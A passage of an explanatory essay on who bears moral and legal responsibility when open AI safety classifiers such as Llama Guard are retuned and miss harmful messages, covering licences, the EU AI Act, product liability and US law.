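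That view is convenient for people at the start of the chain, but there is a good reason for it. The vendor knew that patients would use its app, which Meta or Google could not have known when publishing a classifier for everyone. Standard accounts of blame also support the third premise. In *Designing Responsibility* (2017), the political theorist Dennis Thompson gives two conditions for holding a person morally responsible for an outcome. The person's acts or omissions must be a cause of it, and the person must not have acted in ignorance or under compulsion. Ignorance doesn't excuse anyone who chose not to know or was negligent in not finding out. A vendor of health software that never tests for self-harm is negligent by almost any standard.

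The second premise is weaker if the releaser has not shared its training data and test messages. Suppose the app receives 20,000 messages a month and one in 1,000, or 20 a month, concerns self-harm. Under the acceptance test described earlier, the vendor would need at least 275 messages for that category alone, which would take almost 14 months to collect even if it recognised every one. The vendor could write its own examples, but they would be limited to what its staff could think of. A large releaser probably has suitable messages already, because it needed them to test the original classifier.

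The vendor has the original weights, so it can still compare the two versions on its own messages for a few weeks. This would give only a rough estimate of recall, but it would probably reveal a large drop before many patients had used the app.

Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023), in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*, focus mainly on hosted AI services, whose customers can't inspect the model or see how the provider trained it. They argue that making those customers answer for the model's development gives them a duty they can't fulfil and encourages them to pretend they have. Anyone with open weights is much better placed to fulfil such a duty, but the objection still applies to anything that only the releaser knows, such as which harms were scarce in the original training data.

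The first premise assumes that the retuner and the deployer are one party, or at least act together. In the example, the vendor set the weights and the clinic may set the threshold. Suppose the classifier's recall on self-harm is as follows:

| | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 90% | 86% |
| Vendor's copy | 87% | 60% |

Retuning alone lowers recall by three points, and raising the threshold alone lowers it by four. Together they lower it by 30, because retuning reduced the scores of many self-harm messages to just above 0.5. The vendor tests at 0.5 and sees a small loss. The clinic then raises the threshold with a slider, expecting a small loss because it relies on figures for the original classifier. Neither the vendor nor the clinic controls the result alone.

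*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) argues against holding one party in the chain responsible for the whole of a loss of this kind, which arises from how several parties' decisions interact. It proposes dividing responsibility according to what each party contributed, knew, controlled and could have prevented. On that basis, the vendor should tell the clinic which threshold it tested, and the clinic should either keep that threshold or test the new combination. The last-modifier argument therefore still works if each party answers for the changes it made and the tests it could have run.

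### The case for shared responsibility

The second argument gives the releaser duties too:

1. The releaser invites people to retune the classifier.
2. Some of the resulting degradation is foreseeable.
3. Warnings and a published regression test are cheap.
4. So the releaser owes them.

Makers' documents support the first premise, since Google advertises ShieldGemma as suitable for fine-tuning and Meta encouraged researchers to adapt Llama Guard. The premise is less convincing for someone who merely uploads weights under a permissive licence, because that allows retuning without encouraging it.

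*On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) cautions that the original developer of a model is unlikely to predict the risks of every possible modification. But a developer can be responsible for a retuner's mistake without having predicted it. Thompson argues that an executive who couldn't have foreseen a subordinate's particular error may still be responsible if errors of that kind were probable. Alibaba's team saw in its own experiments that extra safe examples made the classifier more permissive, so it can hardly be surprised if a retuner who adds thousands of them to Qwen3Guard gets the same result.

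A regression test takes more work than a warning, which needs only a paragraph. Two people would need 150 hours in total to read the set of about 9,000 messages worked out earlier, at 30 seconds per message each. That is little work for Meta or Google, which have to test their own models anyway, though it excludes finding the messages. If the releaser publishes the test, retuners could train on it, deliberately or by accident, and people who want to evade the classifier could study what it misses. The releaser can reduce both problems by publishing half the messages and running the other half itself on request, but it can't lawfully publish any child-abuse images.

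The conclusion needs one more premise, because the ease of a precaution doesn't by itself create a duty to take it. A stranger who had read about catastrophic forgetting could have warned the vendor with even less effort, and nobody would say the stranger had a duty to do so. The releaser is different because it encouraged the retuning and knows more about the risk. Anyone who accepts that people in that position have a duty to take easy precautions should accept the argument.

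This argument implies that the releaser has a duty to warn and to supply a test, but not that it should pay for the patient's injury. The vendor remains answerable for what it built. Publishing the test would strengthen the case against the vendor, which could no longer say that it had no self-harm messages to test on. A releaser worried about blame therefore has a selfish reason to publish the test.

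### Three replies on the releaser's behalf

A releaser can reply that it has no control over the weights once people have downloaded them. One of Widder and Nafus's participants compared his work to making a machine that makes pipes, which someone else turns into gun barrels: "I don't know how I stop [harm], because I didn't make the gun." Most people agree that nobody is responsible for what they can't control, but the philosophers van de Poel and Sand point out that this raises the question of what kind of control is necessary for which kind of responsibility. The releaser didn't control the vendor's training data, so it has a good defence against blame for a bad choice of data. This doesn't excuse it from the duty to warn, which requires only control over its own model card on the day it published the classifier, because it had complete control over that card.

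A related excuse is that the vendor would otherwise have retuned another company's classifier. Thompson rejects this kind of reasoning because every company could use it, and then nobody would be responsible.

The second reply is that it seems unfair to give a list of duties to unpaid contributors like event-stream's author, who maintained it for practically nothing. *Opening the sources of accountability*, an essay on free and open-source software in the journal *First Monday*, opposes strict liability (having to pay for harm even without fault) because it would deter people from writing software for critical uses. The essay favors a standard of care that developers adopt themselves. It argues that open projects can do well under such a standard because many people read the code, correct one another and care about their reputations.

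Nobody can find a classifier's missing ability by looking at its weights, but outsiders who have test messages can run the classifier and report what it misses. Parties with more resources have a greater duty to test, but everyone has a duty to be honest about their testing. A volunteer who can't do 150 hours of labelling can still write "I have only tested this on spam" on the model's page.

The third reply is that organisations will release fewer classifiers if releasing them brings more duties. Williams and colleagues think rules for original developers may push them to restrict what others can do with their models. If Meta reacted that way, the operator in Jakarta might have nothing to retrain, and its users could be worse off than with an imperfect copy. Still, a company that has paid to train a classifier is unlikely to withhold it because it must include a paragraph of warnings and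 some test messages it already has. The objection is much stronger against making organisations pay for every harm that a copy of their classifier fails to catch.

Williams and colleagues expect that some regulation of original developers will be necessary, along with voluntary guidance for both them and downstream developers. They write about general models that could help someone build a weapon. A degraded guard model is less dangerous in itself, so their case for binding rules is weaker for guard models, but their case for guidance is about as strong.

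### The hub as a third party

Hugging Face let the retuner publish a copy of the classifier, displayed the copy's page and delivered the files, but it did not train or run the classifier. Gorwa and Veale (2023), in *Moderating model marketplaces*, examined how such platforms handle harmful models and found that the platforms largely set their own rules.

Gorwa and Veale's main example is GPT-4chan. In 2022 the YouTuber Yannic Kilcher trained an open language model on more than 130 million posts from 4chan's notoriously hateful politics board. He let it post there more than 30,000 times and then uploaded it to Hugging Face, which had no content policy for such a case. Three days later the company's chief executive, Clément Delangue, criticised the model but said it could stay if Kilcher added disclaimers and turned off the features that let casual visitors try it. Staff eventually blocked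 access altogether. One user objected that "a model is a tool", and Gorwa and Veale partly agree, since researchers could use the same model to study how to detect abuse.

Kilcher had announced what his model was, so Hugging Face could judge it. A retuned classifier that has lost half its recall on self-harm looks like any other model, and its publisher may not know about the loss. Blaming a hub for missing one such copy among nearly two million models would be unreasonable.

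The hub can do things that nobody else in the chain can. It can ask everyone who uploads a classifier which policy it follows and which harms they tested. It can tell the owners of derivatives when someone reports a fault in the parent, and it can put a notice on a copy's page that the copy's publisher can't remove. It could also test every public derivative of a popular classifier for regressions. If a party's responsibility depends partly on what it could have prevented, the hub should do the first three, because they take little effort and only the hub is placed to do them. Testing is more debatable, because deployers might treat a passing score as approval for their own use, and a clinic needs different things from a classifier than a gaming forum does.

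A hub's duties also become stricter once it knows that a copy is faulty. If a user sends Hugging Face convincing evidence that a popular copy misses most threats, and the page stays the same for six months, Hugging Face can no longer claim it didn't know.

### The problem of many hands

So far "the vendor" has been a single party. In reality, several people at the vendor had a part in the failure:

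- The engineer knew that the training data contained no messages about self-harm, but assumed that someone else would test for them.
- The tester checked what the manager had asked for, which was questions about medicines.
- The manager could have delayed the launch, but didn't know that training on one subject can damage detection of another.

Outside the company, the clinic's buyer knew that patients in crisis would use the app, but felt reassured because the brochure named a famous classifier. The classifier's releaser knew that retuning can degrade a classifier, but had never heard of the app. All of them contributed to the harm, but none had both the knowledge and the power to prevent it.

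This is the problem of many hands, a standard topic since 1980, when Thompson observed in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* that so many officials contribute to a government's decisions that it is hard to hold any of them responsible. According to *Moral Responsibility and the Problem of Many Hands* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, a later book by Ibo van de Poel and colleagues defines the problem as a situation in which a group can reasonably be held responsible for an outcome but no individual member can.

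In 1996, Helen Nissenbaum identified four barriers to accountability in computing: many hands, the belief that bugs are inevitable, the habit of blaming the computer, and companies that own software while disclaiming liability for it. Cooper and colleagues, including Nissenbaum, later revisited these barriers for machine learning. Fine-tuning makes the first barrier worse because the original model is already the work of many people. Cooper and colleagues add that some of the blame may belong to the model's maker if the maker never properly said what the model was for.

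The belief that bugs are inevitable is a particular problem for classifiers. The original missed 10% of self-harm messages, so the vendor can always say that the original would have missed the patient's message too. If the clinic has kept the message, an investigator can easily check this by running it through the original classifier with the original prompt and threshold. If the original flags it, changes by the vendor or clinic caused the miss, and testing each change separately shows which. If the original misses it too, retuning didn't cause this miss, though it may have put every other patient at greater risk. Few other AI failures can be tested this cleanly. Cooper and colleagues say in general that tracing harm to its source is a technical challenge that people can solve, and this test already solves much of it for retuned classifiers.

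Tracing the cause doesn't settle who is to blame, but the excuses are weaker than they first appear. The health app's manager should have asked what happens when a patient mentions suicide, so their ignorance was negligent. The engineer could have written an email. In Thompson's terms, both had a realistic alternative, and both are partly to blame. *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility* (Braham and van Hees, 2009) likewise argues that philosophers have been too quick to conclude that joint action leaves nobody responsible.

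Even so, part of the problem remains, because an unsent email is a small fault and the patient's injury is a great harm. Thompson concedes that the individuals' combined faults may not seem to match the damage an organisation has done. He proposes giving named people the job of finding and fixing weaknesses in the organisation before anything goes wrong, so that everyone knows whom to blame if they don't. These people have to be both knowledgeable and free from pressure, which is difficult because those who know most usually work closely with the people they oversee. *What's my role?* (2024) similarly proposes assigning responsibilities by role while a safety-critical AI system is still in development. At the vendor, one person could have the authority to stop a launch until they had seen recall figures for every category, and their bonus shouldn't depend on the launch date.

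### From one organisation to a chain of them

Nobody has that authority over a whole supply chain. Cobbe and colleagues describe an "accountability horizon", the point beyond which a company can't see who else is involved. A company generally knows whom it deals with directly and may know whom those parties deal with, but it knows little beyond that. The clinic knows the vendor but may not know that the vendor started from a copy a stranger had made from Llama Guard, and Meta doesn't know that the clinic exists.

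Parties who can't see one another tend to assume that someone else has done the checking. Hopkins, Struckman and colleagues (2025), in *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention*, call the result a "nobody's fault" environment, in which each company can plausibly blame another. According to *No One to Blame* (2026), relations between organisations can make accountability for AI impossible, as can systems too opaque for anyone to trace a cause.

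Blame may still fall on somebody, often the wrong person. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026) uses Madeleine Elish's term "moral crumple zone" for the person nearest to a system, who absorbs the blame for failures that others produced, and warns that merely naming a human supervisor doesn't solve the problem. In the clinic, the person nearest to the system would be the night nurse whom the app never alerted. The last-modifier argument directs attention to the end of the chain, so it can produce the same injustice if people apply it by position alone.

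Most of this research is conceptual or draws on small sets of interviews. Widder and Nafus interviewed 27 people, recruited partly through their own contacts, which is enough to show that engineers pass responsibility along but not how common this is. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) finds that researchers have done relatively little to document which organisations depend on which. So it is unclear how often a retuned classifier passes through four or five organisations before reaching the public, and how often one company does everything itself, in which case the horizon hardly matters.

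### Four cases

In the health app case, the vendor is mainly to blame. It chose the training data, knew that patients would use the app and could have compared the retuned copy with the original. If the releaser published no warning, it neglected its own duty, but that neglect contributed to the harm only if the vendor would have read the warning and acted on it. This is doubtful, because the vendor ran no test for self-harm. The clinic also carries some of the blame, because it could have typed 20 messages about suicide into the app before buying it. If the copy's recall had fallen to 60%, the chance of all 20 triggering an alert would have been about one in 27,000.

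A volunteer retrains a classifier on Javanese messages for a student project and publishes the copy. Two years later, 40 companies use it, and it misses a common new way of threatening people. The volunteer was the last to change the weights but can't test the copy on 40 platforms they have never seen, so the second premise of the last-modifier argument fails for them. The premise does hold for the companies, because they have the messages and earn money from the service. If they split the 150 hours of labelling needed for a full regression test, each would do less than four hours.

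The volunteer is also a releaser. Popularity makes it easier to foresee that people rely on the copy, but it doesn't give the volunteer more time to maintain it. It would be fair to expect them to say what they tested, post a notice when someone reports a serious fault, and announce when they stop maintaining the copy. They wouldn't have to fix the faults. If they advertised 90% recall without measuring it, they would be to blame for that even though they are unpaid.

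A social network retunes its classifier to flag fewer messages and save reviewers' time. It measures the result and finds that the retuned classifier misses twice as many harmful messages as before, but the managers launch it anyway. With the figures from the earlier example, the retuned classifier saves about 16 minutes of reviewing for each additional harmful message it misses.

This is the easiest case for the last-modifier argument, because the same company retuned, tested and deployed the classifier. The releaser may still owe everyone a warning, but this platform would have learned nothing from it. Thompson responds to managers who say their budget left them no choice by asking what alternatives they realistically had. Here, they could have accepted the looser classifier for spam and kept the original for threats. The moderators are the most likely to face angry users, though they never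 saw the messages the classifier let through and had no say in the decision.

In a silent replacement, a releaser uploads new weights under the same name without telling anyone. Software that always loads the newest version starts using them the next time it restarts. The new classifier is better on average, but its category codes have changed meaning, as they did between Llama Guard 2 and 3, so some platforms start sending messages to the wrong teams.

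Here the releaser made the last change, and the deployers did nothing. Under the last-modifier argument, the releaser is therefore answerable for the new weights, although it couldn't test them on each deployer's platform. The shared-responsibility argument leads to the same conclusion more directly, since a change of codes is certain to break some users' software and giving notice takes almost no effort. The releaser can't defend the change by saying the new version is better on average, because the deployers had tested the old one and were relying on those results. Cobbe and colleagues note that customers often can't see when a provider updates its model, or lack the means to assess it again.

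The deployers could have protected themselves by pinning the version. A large platform with its own security engineers is partly at fault for not doing so, but a three-person charity has a better excuse. Anyone who had trained an adapter for the old weights is in a worse position, because their software may attach it to the new weights and produce a classifier that neither they nor the releaser has tested. The releaser could have avoided these problems by giving the new weights a new name, as Meta does with each generation of Llama Guard.

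## What licences and law assign to each party

If the patient harmed by the health app sues, who has to pay depends on the law where they live and, to a lesser extent, on the classifier's licence.

### What the licences require

The licences of the main open classifiers all let people retune the weights. They also supply the classifier "as is", which means the releaser doesn't promise that it works or suits any particular use. The licences differ on what people may use a copy for and what they must tell anyone they give it to.

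Granite Guardian, Qwen3Guard, WildGuard and gpt-oss-safeguard come under the permissive Apache 2.0, which requires anyone who distributes changed files to mark them as changed.

ShieldGemma comes under Google's *Gemma Terms of Use* (2026). Anyone who publishes a derivative must include Google's use restrictions as an enforceable term, give recipients a copy of Google's terms and put prominent notices on modified files. Derivatives include new models trained on Gemma's output to perform like Gemma, so a small classifier trained on ShieldGemma's labels may fall under the terms even if it contains none of ShieldGemma's weights.

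Llama Guard 3 is licensed under Meta's *Llama 3.1 Community License Agreement*, and Llama Guard 4 under the *Llama 4 Community License Agreement*. Both require a notice crediting Meta, and Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ* adds that products built on Llama must prominently display "Built with Llama". Neither licence requires a description of changes, so someone who publishes a weakened copy must display its connection to Llama but need not disclose that it has been weakened.

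Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* requires people to tell end users about known dangers of their AI systems. A retuner who measured a large drop in recall and hid it may break that rule, but one who never tested has no known danger to disclose. The policy also denies people and companies based in the EU a licence for Llama 4 models that handle images. Llama Guard 4 accepts images, so a hospital in Munich appears to have no right to retune it, though a vendor in Boston may retune it and sell the product to the hospital.

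| Licence | Classifiers | Changes allowed | Use restrictions passed on to derivatives | Duty to mark changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apache 2.0 | Granite Guardian, Qwen3Guard, WildGuard, gpt-oss-safeguard | any | none | yes |
| Gemma terms | ShieldGemma, and NVIDIA's classifiers built on Gemma | any, for permitted uses | yes, as an enforceable term | yes, prominently |
| Llama licences | Llama Guard 3 and 4 | any, for permitted uses, but apparently none for EU-based users of Llama Guard 4 | yes, through Meta's use policy | no, only credit to Meta |
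| NVIDIA Open Model License | Nemotron Content Safety Reasoning 4B | any that don't weaken a guardrail without a similar replacement | not expressly | no |
| OpenMDW-1.1 | Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety | any | none | no |

None of these licences requires the publisher of a modified classifier to state its recall, its threshold or which harms they tested it on. A line reading "we modified this file" satisfies the Gemma terms even if the modification halved the classifier's recall on threats.

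A classifier can also come under two licences. NVIDIA made Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety by retuning a Gemma model, so NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Model* (2026) lists both OpenMDW-1.1 and Google's Gemma terms. OpenMDW is a short licence from the Linux Foundation. In *For Approval*, the foundation's application to have it recognised as open source, Dolan (2026) notes that it omits Apache's duty to state changes. But the Gemma terms still apply, so anyone who publishes a retuned copy has to mark the modified files and pass on Google's restrictions. A retuner who reads only OpenMDW would miss both duties. Licence terms often get lost between one model and the next, so retuners probably miss such duties often.

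### NVIDIA's guardrail clause

NVIDIA has twice changed its licence terms for users who weaken a model's safety guardrails. The Open Model License it used in June 2024 did not end their rights (NVIDIA, 2024). By April 2025, NVIDIA had added a clause under which anyone who bypassed a guardrail or made it less effective automatically lost the right to use the model. In October 2025, it softened the clause so that users keep their rights if they have a "substantially similar Guardrail appropriate for your use case" (NVIDIA, 2025).

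The softened clause is still in the Open Model License, which governs at least one classifier, according to NVIDIA's *Nemotron-Content-Safety-Reasoning-4B Overview*. But NVIDIA's newer licences have no guardrail clause. NVIDIA (2025) wrote one of them for Nemotron models in December and applies it to Nemotron 3 Content Safety, and NVIDIA (2026) released another, a general agreement, in April. OpenMDW has no guardrail clause either, and Enterprise AI World's *The Linux Foundation Releases OpenMDW 1.1* reports that NVIDIA plans to use it for future Nemotron models.

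It is unclear how the clause applies to a model that is itself a guardrail. The wording covers guardrails "contained in the Model", which fits a chatbot with a built-in filter better than a classifier. If it covers a whole classifier, it covers accidents too, because it doesn't mention intent. The health app's vendor would then have unknowingly lost its rights when it finished training. The clause also covers guardrail "hyperparameters", meaning settings that people choose, so raising a threshold might count.

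The licence also doesn't define "substantially similar". A hospital that retunes the classifier to permit medical advice can argue that its copy is a similar guardrail suited to its use. A copy whose recall on threats fell from 90% to 60% would be hard to defend as similar, but one whose recall fell to 87% might or might not qualify.

No court is publicly known to have enforced this clause, or Meta's ban on intentionally removing safety measures, against someone who retuned a classifier. A releaser would have to discover the breach in a copy it can't monitor, and it would need a legal right to enforce. Copyright protects works that people create, and courts have not settled whether it covers model weights, which a training program calculates. *For Approval* (Colagioia, 2026) quotes a participant in the review of OpenMDW who wrote that "we don't know yet what, if any, legal regime might protect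 models." Without copyright, a releaser has to rely on contract, which binds only those who agreed to it, and someone who got the weights from a third party may not have agreed.

Enforcing the licence wouldn't compensate the patient anyway, because it only ends the retuner's right to use the weights. The "as is" disclaimers bind the vendor, which accepted the licence, but not the patient, who never saw it. NVIDIA's Open Model License deals with this by requiring users to cover NVIDIA's losses if a third party sues over their copy. OpenMDW has no such term.

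### Whether a classifier is a general-purpose model

The EU's AI Act gives most duties to providers and fewer to deployers. A provider develops an AI system or a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. A deployer uses a system in its work. The Act also distinguishes models, such as Llama Guard's weights, from systems, such as a health app that runs them.

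The Act's rules for models apply only to general-purpose ones, which can competently perform a wide range of tasks. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) offer a rough test. A model is probably general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ calculations and it can generate language, or can turn text into images or video. For a language model, the number of calculations is about

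6 × parameters × training tokens

Meta trained Llama 3.1 8B, the model underneath Llama Guard 3, on about 15 trillion tokens. Training therefore took about 6 × 8 billion × 15 trillion = 7.2 × 10²³ floating-point operations, seven times the threshold. Llama Guard 3 also writes its verdicts as text, so it meets both parts of the test.

But the Commission makes an exception for models that can do only a narrow set of tasks, such as one that took 10²⁴ calculations to train but can only transcribe speech. A classifier that can only write "safe" or "unsafe" and a category code seems to fit this exception. It is less clear whether a classifier that keeps the wider abilities of the chat model it came from does too. Of the six main families, gpt-oss-safeguard is the most likely to count as general-purpose, because it accepts any policy and writes out its reasoning.

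The provider of a general-purpose model has to write technical documentation, inform the companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. A free and open-source licence removes the first two duties, except for the most powerful models. Apache 2.0 qualifies, but the Llama licences probably don't, because the Commission rules out licences with extra conditions for companies above a certain number of users. A hub has none of these duties for models that other people upload, since the Commission treats the uploader as the provider.

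### The one-third rule

A retuner can become the provider of the modified model, but the AI Act doesn't specify when. In the Commission's view, this happens only if the retuning significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission treats using more than a third of the original training compute as an indicator of such a change.

For Llama 3.1 8B, the threshold of a third of the original training compute is 2.4 × 10²³ calculations. Retuning the model on 30 million tokens, enough for 200,000 messages of 150 tokens each, takes about 1.4 × 10¹⁸, or about 1/170,000 of the threshold. The retuner would have to train on five trillion tokens to reach it.

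Even NVIDIA's retuning was far below the threshold. NVIDIA trained the four-billion-parameter Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety on fewer than a billion text tokens, going through them five times. That took at most 1.2 × 10²⁰ calculations, plus a smaller amount for images. Retuners who can't find out or estimate the original model's compute may use a third of 10²³ calculations as their threshold, which is more than 200 times NVIDIA's total.

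The compute used to modify a classifier is a poor guide to how much detection ability it loses. The Granite Guardian model that Hossain and colleagues retuned stopped giving usable answers after about 188 small updates, and raising a classifier's threshold can halve its recall without any training.

The European Commission chose a high threshold because it expects a modification of that size to change a model enough to justify new documentation. For the most powerful models, it also expects such modifications to create risks that the original provider couldn't foresee. In its answers to common questions, the Commission adds that most developers should be able to build on existing models without a heavy regulatory burden. It acknowledges in the guidelines that few modifications currently reach the threshold.

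A lower threshold for treating retuners as providers might not have helped the patient much. A retuner who becomes a provider has to document only the modification, and an open-source licence may remove even that duty.

The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. A lawyer could argue that a one-third drop in a classifier's recall is a significant change in its capabilities, however little training caused it. But the lawyer would first have to show that the classifier is general-purpose, which is difficult if it can only detect harm.

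### Systems that contain a retuned classifier

The AI Act's stricter duties apply to high-risk systems. Some systems are high-risk because of their use, for example in hiring, education or law enforcement. Ordinary content moderation is not one of the listed uses. Other systems are high-risk because they are products, or safety components of products, that need an outside safety assessment under existing EU law, as many medical devices do.

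The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for products. It also changed the definition of a safety component, which now covers any component meant to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety, or whose failure endangers them. A classifier that alerts a nurse to suicidal patients fits this definition well, but the product duties apply only if the app around it is also a product that needs an outside assessment.

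If the health app is such a product, its vendor will have to manage its risks, test it and state its accuracy in the instructions. A vendor that checks only questions about medicines would not meet these duties. The duties do not apply to apps already on the market in August 2028 unless their design changes significantly afterwards, so retuning an old app could make them apply. The clinic will have to follow the instructions and monitor the app.

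If the clinic retunes the classifier itself, in a way the vendor didn't foresee in its assessment, the clinic may become the provider. The vendor must then give the clinic technical documentation, information about known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing. The 2026 regulation added these requirements and fines for violating them.

These duties resemble the warning and regression test that a releaser arguably owes on moral grounds, but they don't apply to most releasers. The supplier of a component in a high-risk system must normally agree in writing what help it will give. The Act exempts components publicly available under a free and open-source licence, unless the component is a general-purpose model. IBM therefore probably owes the vendor nothing for Granite Guardian. OpenAI may owe the vendor an agreement about gpt-oss-safeguard, so whether a classifier is general-purpose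 matters more here than under the one-third rule.

Since 2 December 2026, the AI Act has banned certain systems that generate child-abuse images, or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban covers a general image generator if it can foreseeably and repeatedly produce such images and lacks reasonable safeguards. The European Parliament and Council list content classification and filtering among the possible safeguards.

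Suppose a company retunes its image generator's output filter to block fewer swimwear photos, and the filter starts to miss fake nudes. The company may now be selling a banned system, unless its other safeguards are adequate. For a large company, the maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Under the regulation's preamble, safeguards should reduce such output "demonstrably", so good test results from before and after retuning would help the company defend itself.

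The EU's Digital Services Act separately requires all but the smallest platforms that host users' posts to report regularly on their automated moderation, including its accuracy and possible error rate. A platform that relaxed its classifier but kept reporting the old figures would break this law, even if missing any single post would not.

### Compensation for injuries in the EU

The EU's new Product Liability Directive, not the AI Act, gives the patient a right to compensation. It does so through national laws that are due to cover products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. A 1985 directive continues to cover earlier products.

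Under the new directive, a manufacturer is liable for injuries from a defective product, including software, even if it wasn't careless. The patient would have to prove that the app was defective and that the defect caused their injury, which can include medically recognised psychological harm.

The app is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect, so a single miss doesn't prove a defect. A self-harm alert with 60% recall would be hard to defend if the original classifier had 90%, and running the patient's message through both versions could help show whether retuning caused the miss. If the vendor refuses a court order to disclose its test records, the court presumes a defect unless the vendor proves otherwise.

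Someone who substantially modifies another company's product and then sells it or puts it into service counts as its manufacturer. EU or national safety rules may define what is substantial. Where they don't, a modification is substantial if it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way that the original manufacturer didn't foresee in its risk assessment, and also creates a new hazard, changes the existing one or increases the risk.

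This test depends on danger rather than compute, so retuning on 30 million tokens could easily meet it. A clinic that moves a threshold slider probably doesn't substantially modify the app, because the vendor built the slider and should have foreseen its use. A modifier can escape liability by proving that the defect was in a part the modification didn't affect. That defence is hard to use for a retuned classifier, because training can change any of its decisions.

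Free and open-source software is exempt if someone supplies it outside a commercial activity, so the student who published a Javanese classifier is probably exempt. A company that builds the student's classifier into a product it sells is liable for the whole product, including the classifier.

Whether the exemption covers Meta and Google is less clear. They don't charge for their classifiers, but they release them while running a business, and the Llama licences may not count as open source. If the exemption doesn't apply, they could be liable as makers of a defective component, though they would have a good defence if the retuner introduced the defect. An "as is" clause would not be a defence against the patient, because the directive doesn't let companies exclude this liability by contract.

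### Stewards under the Cyber Resilience Act

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act sets lighter duties for open-source software stewards, which are organisations that give sustained support to free software intended for commercial use but don't sell it themselves. ROOST might qualify because of Coop, its review software. A steward must have a cybersecurity policy, cooperate with the authorities and report certain security problems, but the authorities can't fine it for breaking these rules. Most of the Act applies from 11 December 2027.

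The Act is about security, so it matters more for compromised copies than for drift. Its rules could cover a model file that runs malicious code, but a fall in recall after honest retuning isn't in itself a security flaw. A file of weights also may not count as software under the Act, which defines software as computer code. Companies that sell software have stricter duties than stewards. A vendor that builds an open-source component into its app must check the component with due care and report any vulnerability it finds to the maintainers.

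### The United States

The United States has no general federal law on AI liability, so a claim over the health app would mostly depend on state law. To win a negligence case, the patient would have to show that someone owed them a duty of care, breached it and caused the injury. The vendor is the obvious defendant. Many courts hold that a company that takes on a task meant to protect others must do it with reasonable care, at least if people rely on it, so a vendor that sells a suicide alert would struggle to defend itself by arguing that it had no duty to provide one.

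Since January 2026, California has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The rule covers users who retune a classifier, because they have modified it.

Many states also impose strict liability for defective products, but courts disagree about whether software is a product. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal court in Florida let a mother pursue product claims over her son's suicide against the maker of a chatbot app and against Google, as the alleged maker of a component. The case settled before trial, so the court never decided whether her claims should succeed.

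A component maker is usually liable if the component itself was defective, or if the maker took a substantial part in building it into the product and this made the product defective. A releaser that only publishes a working classifier meets neither condition, but one whose engineers help the vendor retune it might be liable.

A case about a meat grinder raises a problem similar to retuning. Hobart sold the grinder with a safety guard, a New York grocery shop removed the guard, and a 17-year-old employee lost his hand. New York's courts don't generally hold a manufacturer liable for its design if the buyer disables a safety feature. But in *Liriano v. Hobart* (1998), the state's highest court held that a manufacturer may still have to warn users about modifications it can foresee. The jury assigned 5% of the companies' responsibility to Hobart and 95% to the shop.

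A court that applied this reasoning to classifiers could excuse a releaser from liability for the retuner's changes but still require it to warn that retuning can reduce detection. But other states have different rules, and a court might not treat a downloadable classifier like a machine.

Platforms have much stronger protection for messages their users write. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act generally shields them from liability for users' posts, so a social network whose retuned classifier misses a threat is unlikely to have to compensate the victim. The law probably doesn't cover replies a company's own chatbot writes, though courts have yet to settle this. It also doesn't excuse false advertising. If a firm tells customers it uses one classifier and secretly runs a weaker copy, the Federal Trade Commission can treat that as deception.

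### Who owes what when a retuned classifier misses harm

| Party | Under the licence | In the European Union | In the United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Releaser | no promise that the classifier works | documentation, if the classifier is general-purpose and not exempt; compensation, if it commercially supplied a defective component | possibly a warning about foreseeable changes; compensation, if the original was defective |
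| Volunteer who publishes a retuned copy | required notices, marked changes and use restrictions, depending on the licence | usually nothing | possibly reasonable care |
| Vendor that retunes a classifier and sells a product | the same as the volunteer, plus NVIDIA's losses under some of its licences | compensation for injuries from a defect, even without fault; testing and stated accuracy from August 2028, if the product is high-risk | reasonable care; possibly compensation without fault |
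| Clinic that uses the product | permitted uses only | care under national law; monitoring from August 2028, if the product is high-risk | reasonable care |
| Social network that retunes for its own use | permitted uses only | accurate reports on its automated moderation | honest claims about its filter, but usually no compensation for users' posts |
| Model hub | required notices on the models it distributes | no provider's duties for other people's uploads | little settled law |
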